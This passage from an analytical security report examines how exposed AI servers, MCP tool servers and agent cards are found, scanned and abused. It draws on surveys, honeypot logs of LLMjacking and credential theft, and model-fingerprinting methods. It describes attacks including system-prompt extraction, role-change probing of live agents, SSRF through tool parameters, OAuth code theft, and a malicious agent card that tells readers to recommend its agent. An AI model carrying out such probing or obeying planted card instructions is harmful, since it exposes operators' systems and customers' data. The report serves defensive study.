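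OpenClaw alone may account for about half of the growth. Its developer first released it in November 2025, under another name, so it could not have been in the October baseline. If its 54,000 panels are part of the 268,000 and few of those machines run another product on the list, the count for all other products grew by roughly 30 percent, which is still fast. This suggests that a single popular release can account for much of the growth in such counts.

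A preview of the same study, Censys (2026), counted more than 294,000 addresses running 43 tools, up from about 183,000. The final report covers one more tool but about 26,000 fewer systems. In August Censys removed suspected fakes from the preview's figures for industrial control systems, but it does not mention doing the same for AI software. The growth rate hardly changed between versions, so it is more reliable than either total.

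The preview also shows that the number of exposed LiteLLM gateways nearly doubled, putting LiteLLM among the fastest-growing products. Attackers were already exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that they could use without logging in. Because a gateway holds its operator's keys for every model provider it uses, a single break-in can expose all of those keys. The study also covers MCP servers, which other researchers have surveyed in more detail.

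### What a count has to state

A reader can interpret a count only if it comes with a date, the method of identifying the software, whether the hosts were live or merely on record, whether they required a login, and whether anyone removed decoys. The best-documented counts still leave gaps:

| Count | Date | Identified by | Live or historical | Login | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, 175,108 (SentinelLABS) | 293 days | Repeated scans | Historical | Not tested | No removal described |
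| Ollama, 10,600 (Censys) | One day, September 2025 | Dedicated scanner, all ports | Live | 1,500 answered a question | Removed by number of services |
| OpenClaw, 21,639 (Censys) | 31 January 2026 | Page title | Current records | Most required a token; no figure | No removal described |
| OpenClaw, 40,214 (SecurityScorecard) | Early February 2026 | Browser icon | Described as live | Not separated | Ruled out, without a described test |
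| OpenClaw, 63,070 (CyberDesserts) | 31 March 2026 | Product fingerprint on four ports | Scanned within about a day | Not separated | No removal described |

Counts depend heavily on the method because scanners recognise software in different ways. Some look for a program that announces its own name, while others combine page content, certificates and the form of the replies. CyberDesserts reports that counts from two methods used on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000. All of these methods miss servers that operators reach through a private tunnel. A company that scans only its own registered addresses will also miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal cloud account.

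The most damaging gap in the OpenClaw data is that none of the three counts in the table shows how many gateways let a stranger in, which is the number closest to what the headlines implied. Researchers have a reason not to measure this, since testing a login means trying to enter somebody else's system. But they can record whether the first page prompts for a token, as Censys did, and publish the share of gateways that don't.

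## Surveys of public MCP servers

Unlike an exposed Ollama server, which may have no tools behind it, an MCP server exists to offer tools. Unless its operator requires a login, it describes them to any program that requests the list. Two surveys from 2026 looked for MCP servers on the public internet. One found that 40.55 percent had no login. The other found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to let a program act on their account without giving it their password. The two figures measure different things, because a server without OAuth may still require another kind of login.

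### How a client learns what a server offers

The program that connects to an MCP server is called a client, and it is usually part of an agent's harness. In versions of the protocol up to November 2025, the exchange had three steps:

1. The client opens a session by sending its name and the protocol version it uses.
2. The server replies with its own name and version and states its abilities, such as offering tools or documents.
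3. The client asks for the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language, and the parameters the tool accepts.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server that offers tools to list them on request. Without that rule, an agent could use only the tools its developer had described to it in advance. When the model picks a tool from the list, the client sends the call.

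The first two steps are now optional. On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) retired the opening exchange and the session, so each request carries its own version and client details. A client can ask for the tools straight away, or first send a discovery request to learn the server's abilities. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*, the reply can also include the server's identity and instructions for using it.

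Both surveys identified servers by the older opening exchange. A scanner that uses only that exchange will miss servers that support only the new version, so later counts could fall even if the number of servers doesn't.

### What a stranger can read in a tool list

Suppose a bicycle retailer runs an MCP server for its customer-service agent and forgets to require a login. A visitor who asks for the tools might receive this invented list:

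| Tool | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| find_customer | Finds a customer record by email address or phone number | Email or phone |
| list_orders | Returns a customer's orders and delivery addresses | Customer number |
| issue_refund | Refunds an order. Refunds over £200 need a manager's code | Order number, amount, manager's code (optional) |
| send_email | Sends a message from the support address | Recipient, subject, text |
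| search_handbook | Searches the staff handbook and supplier contracts | Search words |

This single reply provides most of a capability map. Zenity's researchers needed several emails to get similar information from their test support agent. The visitor can see that the first tool supplies the customer number the second one needs. The refund tool's description reveals a company rule, and because the code is optional, the server may rely on the model to follow that rule instead of enforcing it. The email tool accepts any recipient, so an attacker could use it to send data out of the company. The last tool reveals a knowledge source.

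The visitor doesn't need prompt injection to use any of this. Someone chatting with an agent has to get the model to call a tool, but a client connected to the MCP server calls the tool directly. The model isn't involved, so its training and instructions can't prevent the call.

The list doesn't show which account the server uses to reach the company's systems, so the visitor can't tell whether the customer search covers real customers or a test database. It also doesn't show which agents depend on the server, and its descriptions may be wrong or out of date.

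MCP lets an operator hide a server's tools from callers who are not allowed to use them. The server can tailor its tool list to each caller's login, and the list may be empty.

### 7,973 live servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with passive reconnaissance, searching Shodan and FOFA, a similar service, for traces typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidates, each a distinct combination of network address and port. They then sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP session, and 7,973 returned a valid reply.

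Of these live servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without a login. Another 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29 percent) used a static token or API key, a fixed secret that the operator gives to users.

Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 live servers and found one false positive, a service that used a similar message format but had no MCP tools. This is good evidence that the survey counted real MCP servers, but weaker evidence of how many separate installations there were. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 of the OAuth servers and discarded 387 as duplicates, such as several addresses leading to the same service, and another 32 that needed no login. If duplicates are as common among the other servers, the number of distinct installations is well below 7,973.

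Zhou and colleagues also examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. One belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use and mistakenly left out the login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records in a customer database, containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses, which are useful for fraud and phishing. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

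The paper doesn't give the size of that selection. One serious exposure among 20 servers would suggest that well over a hundred of the 3,233 had a similar one, while one among 500 would suggest about six. The case shows that a forgotten login can expose real customers, but not how often this happens.

### 640 servers and 414 tests

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched more widely and then tested how the servers behaved. The eleven sources were three internet-scanning services, three directories of MCP servers, two code-hosting sites, two package registries, and the public logs of website security certificates. A certificate can reveal a server that no directory lists, because it includes the server's name, which often contains "mcp".

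Padilla confirmed 640 different servers in four runs between 15 and 24 July. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 21,000 Padilla cites from a Censys search in May. Padilla then ran automated tests on 414 of the 640 and found that 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth.

The tests show how an attacker can use a tool list to choose what to try. Padilla's scanner saved each server's tool names and descriptions and used them to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. A second program chose its tests based on the tools' parameters. If a tool accepted a web address, for example, the program tested whether it would also contact addresses inside the server's own network. One tool took 11.9 seconds to respond to such a request, instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla concluded that the tool could reach the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The delay suggests that the server attempted the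 connection, but it doesn't prove that any credentials could be read. Both programs are open source, so attackers can use them too.

Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tool instances that appeared able to run shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) without requiring a login. Someone who can run such commands may be able to take over the machine. Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so the count is based largely on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. Some of the tools may run commands only inside a sandbox, and others may belong to decoys.

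The figure also counts tools, and one server can offer many. Padilla's third run rated 41 servers critical, a rating the paper associates with shell access that needs no login, so the 687 tools were probably concentrated on a small minority of the 640 servers.

### Reconciling the two surveys

A server protected by an API key has a login but no OAuth, so it counts towards Padilla's 91.8 percent but not towards the 40.55 percent from Zhou and colleagues. Adding the servers with static keys to the open ones in Zhou and colleagues' survey gives the comparable figure, 69.55 percent.

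| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched | 2 | 11 |
| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers without OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Servers without any login | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 (one run) |

By the measure in the last row, Padilla's servers were less open than those in the larger survey, although the headline figures suggest the opposite. In the only run for which Padilla reports the number, 106 of 464 servers let a visitor use tools without any credential. Padilla's discussion obscures this result by calling 91.8 percent the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

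That leaves a gap of 22 percentage points in the share without OAuth, and the way Padilla selected servers could explain all of it. The scanner confirmed only servers that completed the opening exchange, so it would have missed any that demand a login at once. Padilla also left 226 of the 640 confirmed servers untested because they refused the test messages, gave non-standard replies or had gone offline. The share of confirmed servers without OAuth would be 59 percent if all 226 used it and 95 percent if none did, a range that includes the figure from Zhou and colleagues.

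Where each survey found its servers probably matters too. Code-hosting sites and package registries lead to many hobby projects, whose developers have little reason to set up OAuth. FOFA and Shodan can miss servers behind a content-delivery network, as many commercial services are. The larger survey is the better guide to how common logins are, because it classified every server it confirmed. Padilla's is more informative about what the tools behind an open server can do.

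### What fast turnover does to a target list

Padilla's third run confirmed 464 servers on 21 July. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6 percent) no longer answered as MCP servers. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, automated tests and servers running on developers' laptops.

Some of the missing servers may only have failed to answer in time. The scanner timed out after ten seconds, and free hosting services often put idle programs to sleep. The number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs, while the list of candidates grew by only 13 percent, which suggests that the scanner's success rate varied from run to run.

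Either way, an attacker's list of servers goes out of date quickly. If 41.6 percent of servers disappeared every three days, only a fifth would remain after nine days. The real decline is probably slower, because short-lived servers drop out first and leave a more stable group behind, as in the long survey of Ollama hosts. An attacker can scan again shortly before an attack or attack each server as soon as a scan finds it. Old search-engine records become less useful, and the address of one company's server may now belong to somebody else.

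Only 9 of the 41 critical servers, the most dangerous group, disappeared in those three days (22 percent), compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it comes from a single pair of runs. Padilla suggests that the critical servers stay online because they support real work. An attacker who looks only for shell access would therefore have a shorter list of targets that stays accurate for longer.

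A vulnerable server can disappear without anyone having fixed the problem. The same code can return at a new address with the same flaw, and a researcher who wants to warn the owner may no longer be able to find the server.

### Registries as directories of targets

Public registries help both developers and attackers find MCP servers. Smithery, one of the directories Padilla searched, lists commercially deployed servers and documents their tools. An attacker can read that documentation without sending anything to the server.

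*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined an MCP registry in August 2026, when 17,190 of its servers, or 79.4 percent, linked to a code repository. The study recovered 69,027 tool definitions from public code without running or contacting any server. Collecting the data took about eight hours. The published dataset replaces server identities with scrambled codes so that nobody can use it as a target list, but an attacker could repeat the collection because the registry and repositories remain public.

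A registry entry is a weaker lead than a reply from a live server. Many packages run only on users' computers, where outsiders can't reach them. The published code may also differ from the version a company runs, and 41 percent of the servers in the registry had released more than one version.

One argument for keeping registries open is that agents can't use services they can't find. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) proposes that any agent should be able to get a directory of a domain's agents from the domain name alone, so that new agents don't become "information islands". An Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops many internet standards, would give MCP servers a standard location where clients could look for them and read their login requirements before connecting. Both designs would save attackers much of the work of finding agents and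 servers.

Open registries also have security benefits. Companies can check them for servers that employees have published without permission. Padilla recommends that registries show whether each server requires a login. This would warn developers away from careless operators, but it would also point attackers to the servers that don't require one.

Closing the registries would hide little, because certificate logs and scanning services would still reveal many of the same machines. Zhou and colleagues found the servers they studied, including the one with the customer records, without using a registry. Internal servers like that one gain nothing from a public listing, so the argument for open registries does not apply to them. For a server meant for the public, what an anonymous visitor can do after finding it matters more than whether it is listed.

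### The specification's login rules

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, set no login requirement for remote servers. Later versions added detailed rules, but none of them made a login compulsory:

| Version | Main change | Login compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers | No |
| March 2025 | OAuth introduced for servers reached over the web | No |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a login token was issued for them | No |
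| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves through a document published on the web | No |
| July 2026 | Automatic registration of new clients deprecated | No |

Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, which is easy to misread. The March 2025 specification calls authorization "OPTIONAL" and explains how operators can provide it if they choose to (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses the same word, so an operator can follow the current specification in full and still let anyone use every tool.

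Padilla traces this to the protocol's origins. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one computer, where the operating system already blocks outside access. Remote connections came later, and the quickest setup still produces a server without a login. Padilla recommends making OAuth the default for remote servers, so operators would have to turn it off deliberately. Microsoft made a similar change to Copilot Studio, and some builders turned the login off anyway. A compulsory login would also be a nuisance on servers that offer only public information, such as weather forecasts.

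Requiring OAuth doesn't help much if the operator sets it up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client and choose where the server sent its login codes. An attacker could register their own address, persuade a user to approve the login, and receive the code that gives access to the user's account. The researchers chose only servers that advertised automatic registration, so the 119 were not a random sample. The July 2026 version of the MCP specification deprecates that feature but keeps it for compatibility with older systems.

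### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol Google released in April 2025 to let agents delegate tasks to one another. An agent that uses it can publish an agent card, a file at a standard location on its website. The card gives the agent's name, purpose, skills and address, and may include example requests and the login methods the agent accepts. Like MCP, A2A doesn't require a login.

An agent card gives less detail about parameters than an MCP tool list, but it describes the agent itself. Before an attacker sends the agent any messages, the card may also show which login the agent requires. A request for the card, like a visit to a company's website, is hard to tell from a legitimate one.

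Very few websites have published such cards so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web archive and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This is probably an undercount, because they checked registered domains and could have missed cards on subdomains. They also accepted only files with every field that version 1.0 of the protocol requires, which may have excluded older cards.

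Their study concerns a different danger, dishonest cards that mislead the agents reading them. They judged 282 of the cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not try to use the agents behind the cards or report how many required a login, so there is no A2A figure to compare with the 40.55 percent of MCP servers that were open to anyone.

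## What honeypots record about who is scanning

Honeypots, decoy systems that record what visitors do to them, provide some evidence of whether anyone hostile is looking for exposed servers. Surveys of those servers show only what strangers could reach. Most of the honeypots described here imitate a carelessly configured model server, gateway or MCP server. Their logs from late 2025 to December 2026 show that people constantly take inventory of AI servers. Most visitors seem to want a model they can use for free, and far fewer show an interest in agents.

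### What a decoy can and cannot show

A honeypot is a decoy with no customers, so almost everyone who contacts it is scanning. It can record every request in full, along with its time and source address. Connection details often show that many addresses are running the same software.

A honeypot's log doesn't show what a visitor intends. For its 2025 count, Censys sent two harmless questions to thousands of Ollama servers. Any honeypot among them would have logged the same traffic as a criminal's first check. The log also doesn't show who the visitor is, because an address identifies only a machine, which may be rented, shared or hijacked.

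A honeypot also cannot show what happened to real systems. A visitor who reads a decoy's list of models and leaves may have done the same on a thousand real servers and returned to some of them. Censys could often recognise decoys by their implausible number of services. Careful attackers may avoid decoys, so the logs probably overrepresent careless ones.

### GreyNoise's 91,403 sessions

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns.

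In the smaller campaign, the senders tried to make the decoys connect to machines they had chosen. Ollama can download a model from an address given in a request, so they sent requests containing the addresses of those machines. They tried a similar method on software that handles text messages. An attacker can sometimes use a server that makes such connections to get into a private network. The campaign peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

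GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. The attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 percent of the attacks shared one technical fingerprint, which suggests a single tool. The calls were meant to reach a public service that testers use to confirm such flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* says the senders were more likely threat actors than researchers, but offers no evidence about who they were. Criminals can use the same tools as researchers, so the tools don't show which view is right.

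The larger campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88 percent of all those the decoys recorded over the whole period. The senders tried more than 73 model endpoints, using the request formats of both OpenAI and Google. That figure counts endpoints tried on decoys, not victims. The endpoints covered every major model family, including commercial models such as Claude, which nobody can download and run on an Ollama server. GreyNoise concludes that the senders were looking for misconfigured gateways that would pass a stranger's request to a commercial provider at the owner's expense.

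### Why the questions were bland

The most common message was "hi", which GreyNoise counted 32,716 times. The second was a question about the number of states in the United States, sent 27,778 times. A longer version, sent 17,979 times, added requests for the date and the model's name. Another 8,073 messages were empty, and 2,024 were questions about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". These add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions in the campaign, so either some sessions contained several messages or the count includes other traffic.

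GreyNoise believes the senders wanted to learn which models would answer without setting off an alarm. Real users type greetings too, so a filter that looks for suspicious words wouldn't flag them. Short questions also use few tokens, and a program can easily check the answers. The question about the number of states has one right answer. Older models often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", so that question gives a rough idea of a model's quality. There are more systematic ways to identify a model, but a scanner may only need to know that a capable one is answering.

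Later scanners also checked for fakes. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by Vectoral, which sells fraud detection to AI providers. The most common type of test question was a riddle about a farmer's sheep. The numbers in it changed every time, so a decoy with prepared answers would get it wrong. Other visitors told the model not to repeat the name they had used for it, apparently because they suspected servers of passing off one model as another.

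The two addresses GreyNoise reported sent blandly worded requests, but they averaged about 7,300 sessions a day, or five a minute, which anyone counting requests would notice.

### Why GreyNoise suspected professionals

GreyNoise called the sender a "professional threat actor" and inferred that the results were feeding a larger operation to break into systems. It based this judgement mainly on what the two addresses had done before. Its sensors had recorded more than four million contacts from them, including attempts to exploit over 200 known vulnerabilities.

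The history is good evidence that whoever used these machines was not just measuring the internet. Researchers test for known flaws, but seldom for hundreds of unrelated ones from the same two addresses. Hosting companies reassign addresses, so older parts of the history may belong to an earlier customer. But one of the flaws became public only in December 2025, so at least part of the history is recent.

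The repeated requests fit less well with the further claim that the senders were building a list of targets. Building a list takes only one good answer from each server, but these senders kept returning to the same network of decoys. They would have more reason to keep asking if they already sold or used access to models and wanted to know whether each one still worked.

### Two heavy callers and a thousand light ones

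Zenity Labs ran decoys imitating Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe and OpenClaw from 22 February to 3 June 2026. More than 1,400 addresses contacted them. The averages in the last column are calculated from Zenity's rounded totals:

| Activity | Requests | Addresses | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that a server is alive, or reading its version | About 60,000 | 235 | About 255 |
| Reading the list of available models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 | About 31 |
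| Asking the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 | About 8 |

Visitors rarely asked a model what it was, presumably because they could already see its name in the server's list. The few who did asked in more than four languages, including Russian and Chinese.

Two addresses probably account for nearly three-quarters of the requests in the first row. One sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models on an Ollama decoy, 20,952 requests in total. The other sent "hello" to 31 models on a LiteLLM decoy in about 23,000 requests, while trying 40 access keys. Zenity Labs discusses both under model identification, but greetings fit its description of liveness checks, and the count of 446 identity questions is far too small to include them. If the greetings do belong in the first row, the other 233 addresses there sent about 70 requests each.

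The number of addresses therefore shows how widespread the interest is better than the number of requests does. By that measure, reading model lists was the most common activity. The first heavy caller may have been a program checking that the service was still running, rather than someone exploring. Its 2,619 greetings would come to about one an hour for each model if they were spread evenly over the whole period, which would fit such a program, but Zenity Labs does not report how they were spread.

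Lenhard's larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Over four weeks from late October 2026, Vectoral's decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Inventory requests, such as model lists and version checks, made up 76.5 percent of the total. Only about 6 percent of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything.

### From scanning to a planned attack

Zenity Labs concludes that its decoys recorded "an active, automated reconnaissance campaign". It acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques, but argues that the volume and the lack of any verified intent suggest the campaign was malicious. It also found that security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious.

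None of these arguments is strong. Two addresses sent nearly half of the requests in the table, so we can infer little about the other 1,400 from the volume. Scanning with no verified intent could equally be research. The bad reputations are stronger evidence, but security services often flag an address because it scans other people's machines. If that is why they flagged these nine, the flags only confirm that the addresses scan a lot. GreyNoise's evidence is better because it includes attempts to exploit specific flaws.

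Researchers can also do more than ask harmless questions. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways by the security company Wiz. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. If such a scan reached a decoy, the decoy could log an attempt with a default key, much like those from Zenity's second heavy caller. That caller is still hard to explain as a survey, because a survey wouldn't need 40 keys and 23,000 requests against the same decoy.

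Many visitors who are neither researchers nor preparing a break-in probably want to use a model at its owner's expense, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. That motive explains why scanners focus on which models a server offers and whether they respond. Someone planning to manipulate an agent would care more about its tools and data, which very few visitors asked about.

### The address that led to a reseller

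One of GreyNoise's two addresses appears in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), an investigation of stolen model access. The security company Pillar Security ran a honeypot for 40 days from December 2025 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Cohen and Fogel connect some of them to an online marketplace that sells discounted, unauthorized access to more than thirty model providers.

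They describe an operation with three stages:

1. Scanners, or public search services such as Shodan, find exposed AI servers.
2. A second set of machines checks each server by trying placeholder keys, listing its models and judging the quality of its answers.
3. The marketplace sells the access, at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price according to Cohen and Fogel, and advertises on the messaging services Discord and Telegram.

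The address they name for the second stage produced 30,514 of the sessions GreyNoise recorded, or 38 percent of the larger campaign it saw. Two companies with separate decoys recorded the same machine checking AI servers, and one of them found a business that would profit from the results. This is the strongest link between scanning and later abuse in these records, and it would also explain why the same simple questions were repeated so often.

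The evidence linking the marketplace to the scanning still has gaps. The marketplace operates from the same block of 256 addresses as the machine that does the checking, at a hosting company known for ignoring complaints, but other customers may use that block too. Cohen and Fogel identify the marketplace's operator by an alias on its administration page, but the alias doesn't show who runs the scanner. They also note that the checks came an average of two to eight hours after public scanning activity. But scanners visit exposed servers all the time, so almost any visit will follow another within a few hours. Cohen and Fogel also don't trace access from a particular victim's server to a particular sale.

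The link also covers only one of the two addresses. The other, with 49,955 sessions, belongs to a different hosting company, though GreyNoise treats both as a single campaign.

Closing every open server would not end the trade, because resellers have other sources of supply. Lenhard describes a market that relies on stolen keys and on accounts registered in bulk. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. The incidents were part of a series of attacks that led to large-scale LLMjacking.

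### From theft to use in ten seconds

Decoy credentials can show more than decoy servers because they raise an alert when somebody tries to use them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of honeypots with fake Amazon cloud credentials in files that web servers sometimes expose by mistake. Over six days, visitors from six rented Google machines took more than fifty sets of credentials.

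On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials. Within ten seconds it had tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest generative model. All nineteen attempts failed because the credentials gave no access to anything. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, also within ten seconds.

Using stolen credentials shows that the activity was not an innocent survey, which a model list alone cannot show. It doesn't show why the thief wanted the model. The author suggests that the thief may have been testing the credentials before selling them, using the model directly, or finding out what else the credentials could open. In a separate operation, the credentials were used from different addresses than the ones used to steal them, so an investigator who followed only the thieves' addresses would have missed the later use.

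The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server for Flowise, a platform on which companies connect models to databases, credentials and other tools. According to Sekoia's October 2026 account, an intruder stole the decoy's credentials and then tried to use the decoy's agent to help attack others, giving it material from real reconnaissance.

Other reports describe attackers who gain control of the software around a model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. Mining doesn't require a model, so someone who attacks an AI gateway may have no interest in AI.

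### How much of the traffic concerns agents

The first test with MCP decoys found no attacks aimed at MCP. In autumn 2025 GreyNoise set up one server with no login, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with a deliberately exposed key. Scanners found all of them within days, but sent only the generic probes that every machine on the internet receives. GreyNoise concluded that MCP servers were being noticed but not yet targeted.

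That result soon went out of date. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026) summarises attempts to inject commands into MCP servers in the week ending 9 January. By late January, Cohen and Fogel attributed 60 percent of the traffic at Pillar's honeypot to MCP reconnaissance by a separate actor. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Wiz's decoys had captured real attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including prompt injection.

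Searches for MCP and other tool servers made up only 1.4 percent of requests in Lenhard's logs, so Pillar's 60 percent is not typical. Vectoral's decoys imitated model servers, which would give MCP scanners little reason to stay. Lenhard gives 2,161 as both the number of tool-server requests and the number of addresses that sent them. Since 1.4 percent of the total is about 6,000 requests, 2,161 is probably the number of addresses. In that case, about a fifth of all visitors looked for a tool server, but each tried only a few times.

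Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from a small, ordinary web server with no AI software. Scanners sent only about 200 requests looking for AI systems or their configuration files, and older kinds of scanning were far more common. But 49 addresses sent correctly formed opening messages for an MCP session, more than in any other category. These scanners would have recognised a real MCP server if one had answered.

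The number of addresses, 49, can't establish Santander Pelaez's conclusion that this was a broad, distributed scan and not the work of one researcher. GreyNoise recorded 62 addresses in 27 countries that were apparently running one tool, and thought researchers were probably behind it.

Some of Lenhard's visitors tried to replace the model that a decoy offered, which is a more direct danger to agents. If this worked on a real server, an agent that relied on the server would receive its tool calls from a model the attacker controlled. The attacker wouldn't need to find the agent or send it a message.

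### Scanners that pose as AI companies

Some scanners pose as AI companies' crawlers. Programs that visit websites send a name with their requests, and AI companies publish their crawlers' names so that site owners can let them in. In August 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* described scanners that used the names of 13 crawlers from eight companies while requesting files that often contain passwords, cloud keys and other secrets.

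The scanners copied the names of real crawlers exactly, including that of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. But crawler operators publish the addresses their crawlers use, and a forger can't easily send requests from those. GreyNoise found almost equal numbers of requests under six of the names, all from the same 824 addresses, although the names belong to unrelated crawlers. None of these requests was for the file in which websites tell crawlers what they may read.

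*Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests using the six names came from 795 separate networks in a month. The matching names and volumes suggest shared control, or at least shared software, though an operation that wide could easily be mistaken for hundreds of independent scanners. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* supports the general finding, reporting more than six million requests from fake AI crawlers looking for private files.

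These scanners may not have been looking for agents, since the same files can hold the keys to any cloud service. But the lists scanners used against hrbrmstr's decoys also included the places where coding agents keep settings and credentials. Some of those settings contain the addresses of MCP servers, so one exposed file can reveal both a tool server and the key to it.

### Scanners that run on AI

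AI agents now do some of the scanning themselves. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers 15 publicly available frameworks that use language models to investigate and break into systems with little human help. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet threats, found about 4,200 exposed installations of these frameworks on 23 November 2026. ARTEX accounted for around 70 percent of installations on most days.

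In the two weeks to that date, Shadowserver's honeypots recorded more than 10,000 events from more than 80 addresses running such frameworks. That is few compared with the 4,200 installations, but it is weak evidence of how many are hostile, because their users may attack through other machines and security teams use some of the frameworks to test their own systems. Shadowserver also recognises only installations that are visible from the internet, so both figures omit operators who hide theirs.

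Shadowserver's honeypots record attacks on many kinds of systems, so the 10,000 events do not measure interest in AI agents. Amazon's decoys provide evidence more closely connected to agents. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, attackers used ARTEX against LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, to steal the model provider keys they store. That evidence also comes from decoys, not from a victim.

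### Attackers in conversation with live agents

Decoy model servers reveal little about how attackers treat a working agent that has customers, tools and documents. Companies that filter the messages sent to their clients' agents can observe this better. *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* (Underhill, 2025) reports what the security company Lakera found in its customers' traffic over 30 days in late 2025.

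The attackers most often tried to obtain the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which can describe an agent's tools and rules. Others first tried emotional appeals, contradictory instructions and sudden changes of role to see how the agent reacted. Lakera interprets this as a search for weak points in the agent's refusals. Lakera also recorded attempts to extract confidential data from document stores connected to agents.

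This traffic is much closer to reconnaissance against agents than a greeting sent to an Ollama server is, because the senders were trying to learn an agent's rules and limits. But Underhill doesn't give the number of attackers, conversations or affected customers, or explain how Lakera told attackers apart from curious users or companies testing their own agents, who might type the same things. Lakera also sells protection against these attacks, and its customers may not be typical of companies with agents.

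## Identifying the model and software behind an agent

After finding an agent, an attacker may want to know which model makes its decisions and which harness runs it. The available methods depend on the attacker's access to the agent. Some attackers can chat with it, some run a website or online service that it visits while working for somebody else, and some can see only its encrypted network traffic.

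Researchers report scores above 95 percent from all three positions, but in those tests the identification software had a list of possible models that always included the right one.

### Questioning an agent directly

The simplest method is to ask the agent which model it is, as a few visitors to Zenity Labs' decoys did, but the answers are unreliable. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8 percent) named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini all ten times. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) explains that such mistakes often arise because developers train models on text written by other companies' models. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

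LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever instructions its operator has added. These include questions about the model's own training, requests it will refuse, moral questions, and text that mixes languages. Refusals work well because each model has its own way of phrasing them, which the operator's instructions seldom change. Even if a model gives the wrong name for itself, that answer helps identify it as long as it is consistent.

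The researchers chose eight questions that worked well together from about 50 candidates. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. It converts each question and answer into numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the eight pairs with patterns it has learned. The researchers trained it on answers from 42 model versions, each run in 75 configurations that varied the system prompt, the randomness of the answers and, in some cases, the documents supplied with the question. They tested it with settings that had not appeared in training.

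LLMmap identified the right version 95.3 percent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 percent with the first three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85 percent, mainly because it confused that model with another company's modified version of it. This mistake may not matter to an attacker, since a modified model may keep many of the original's weaknesses.

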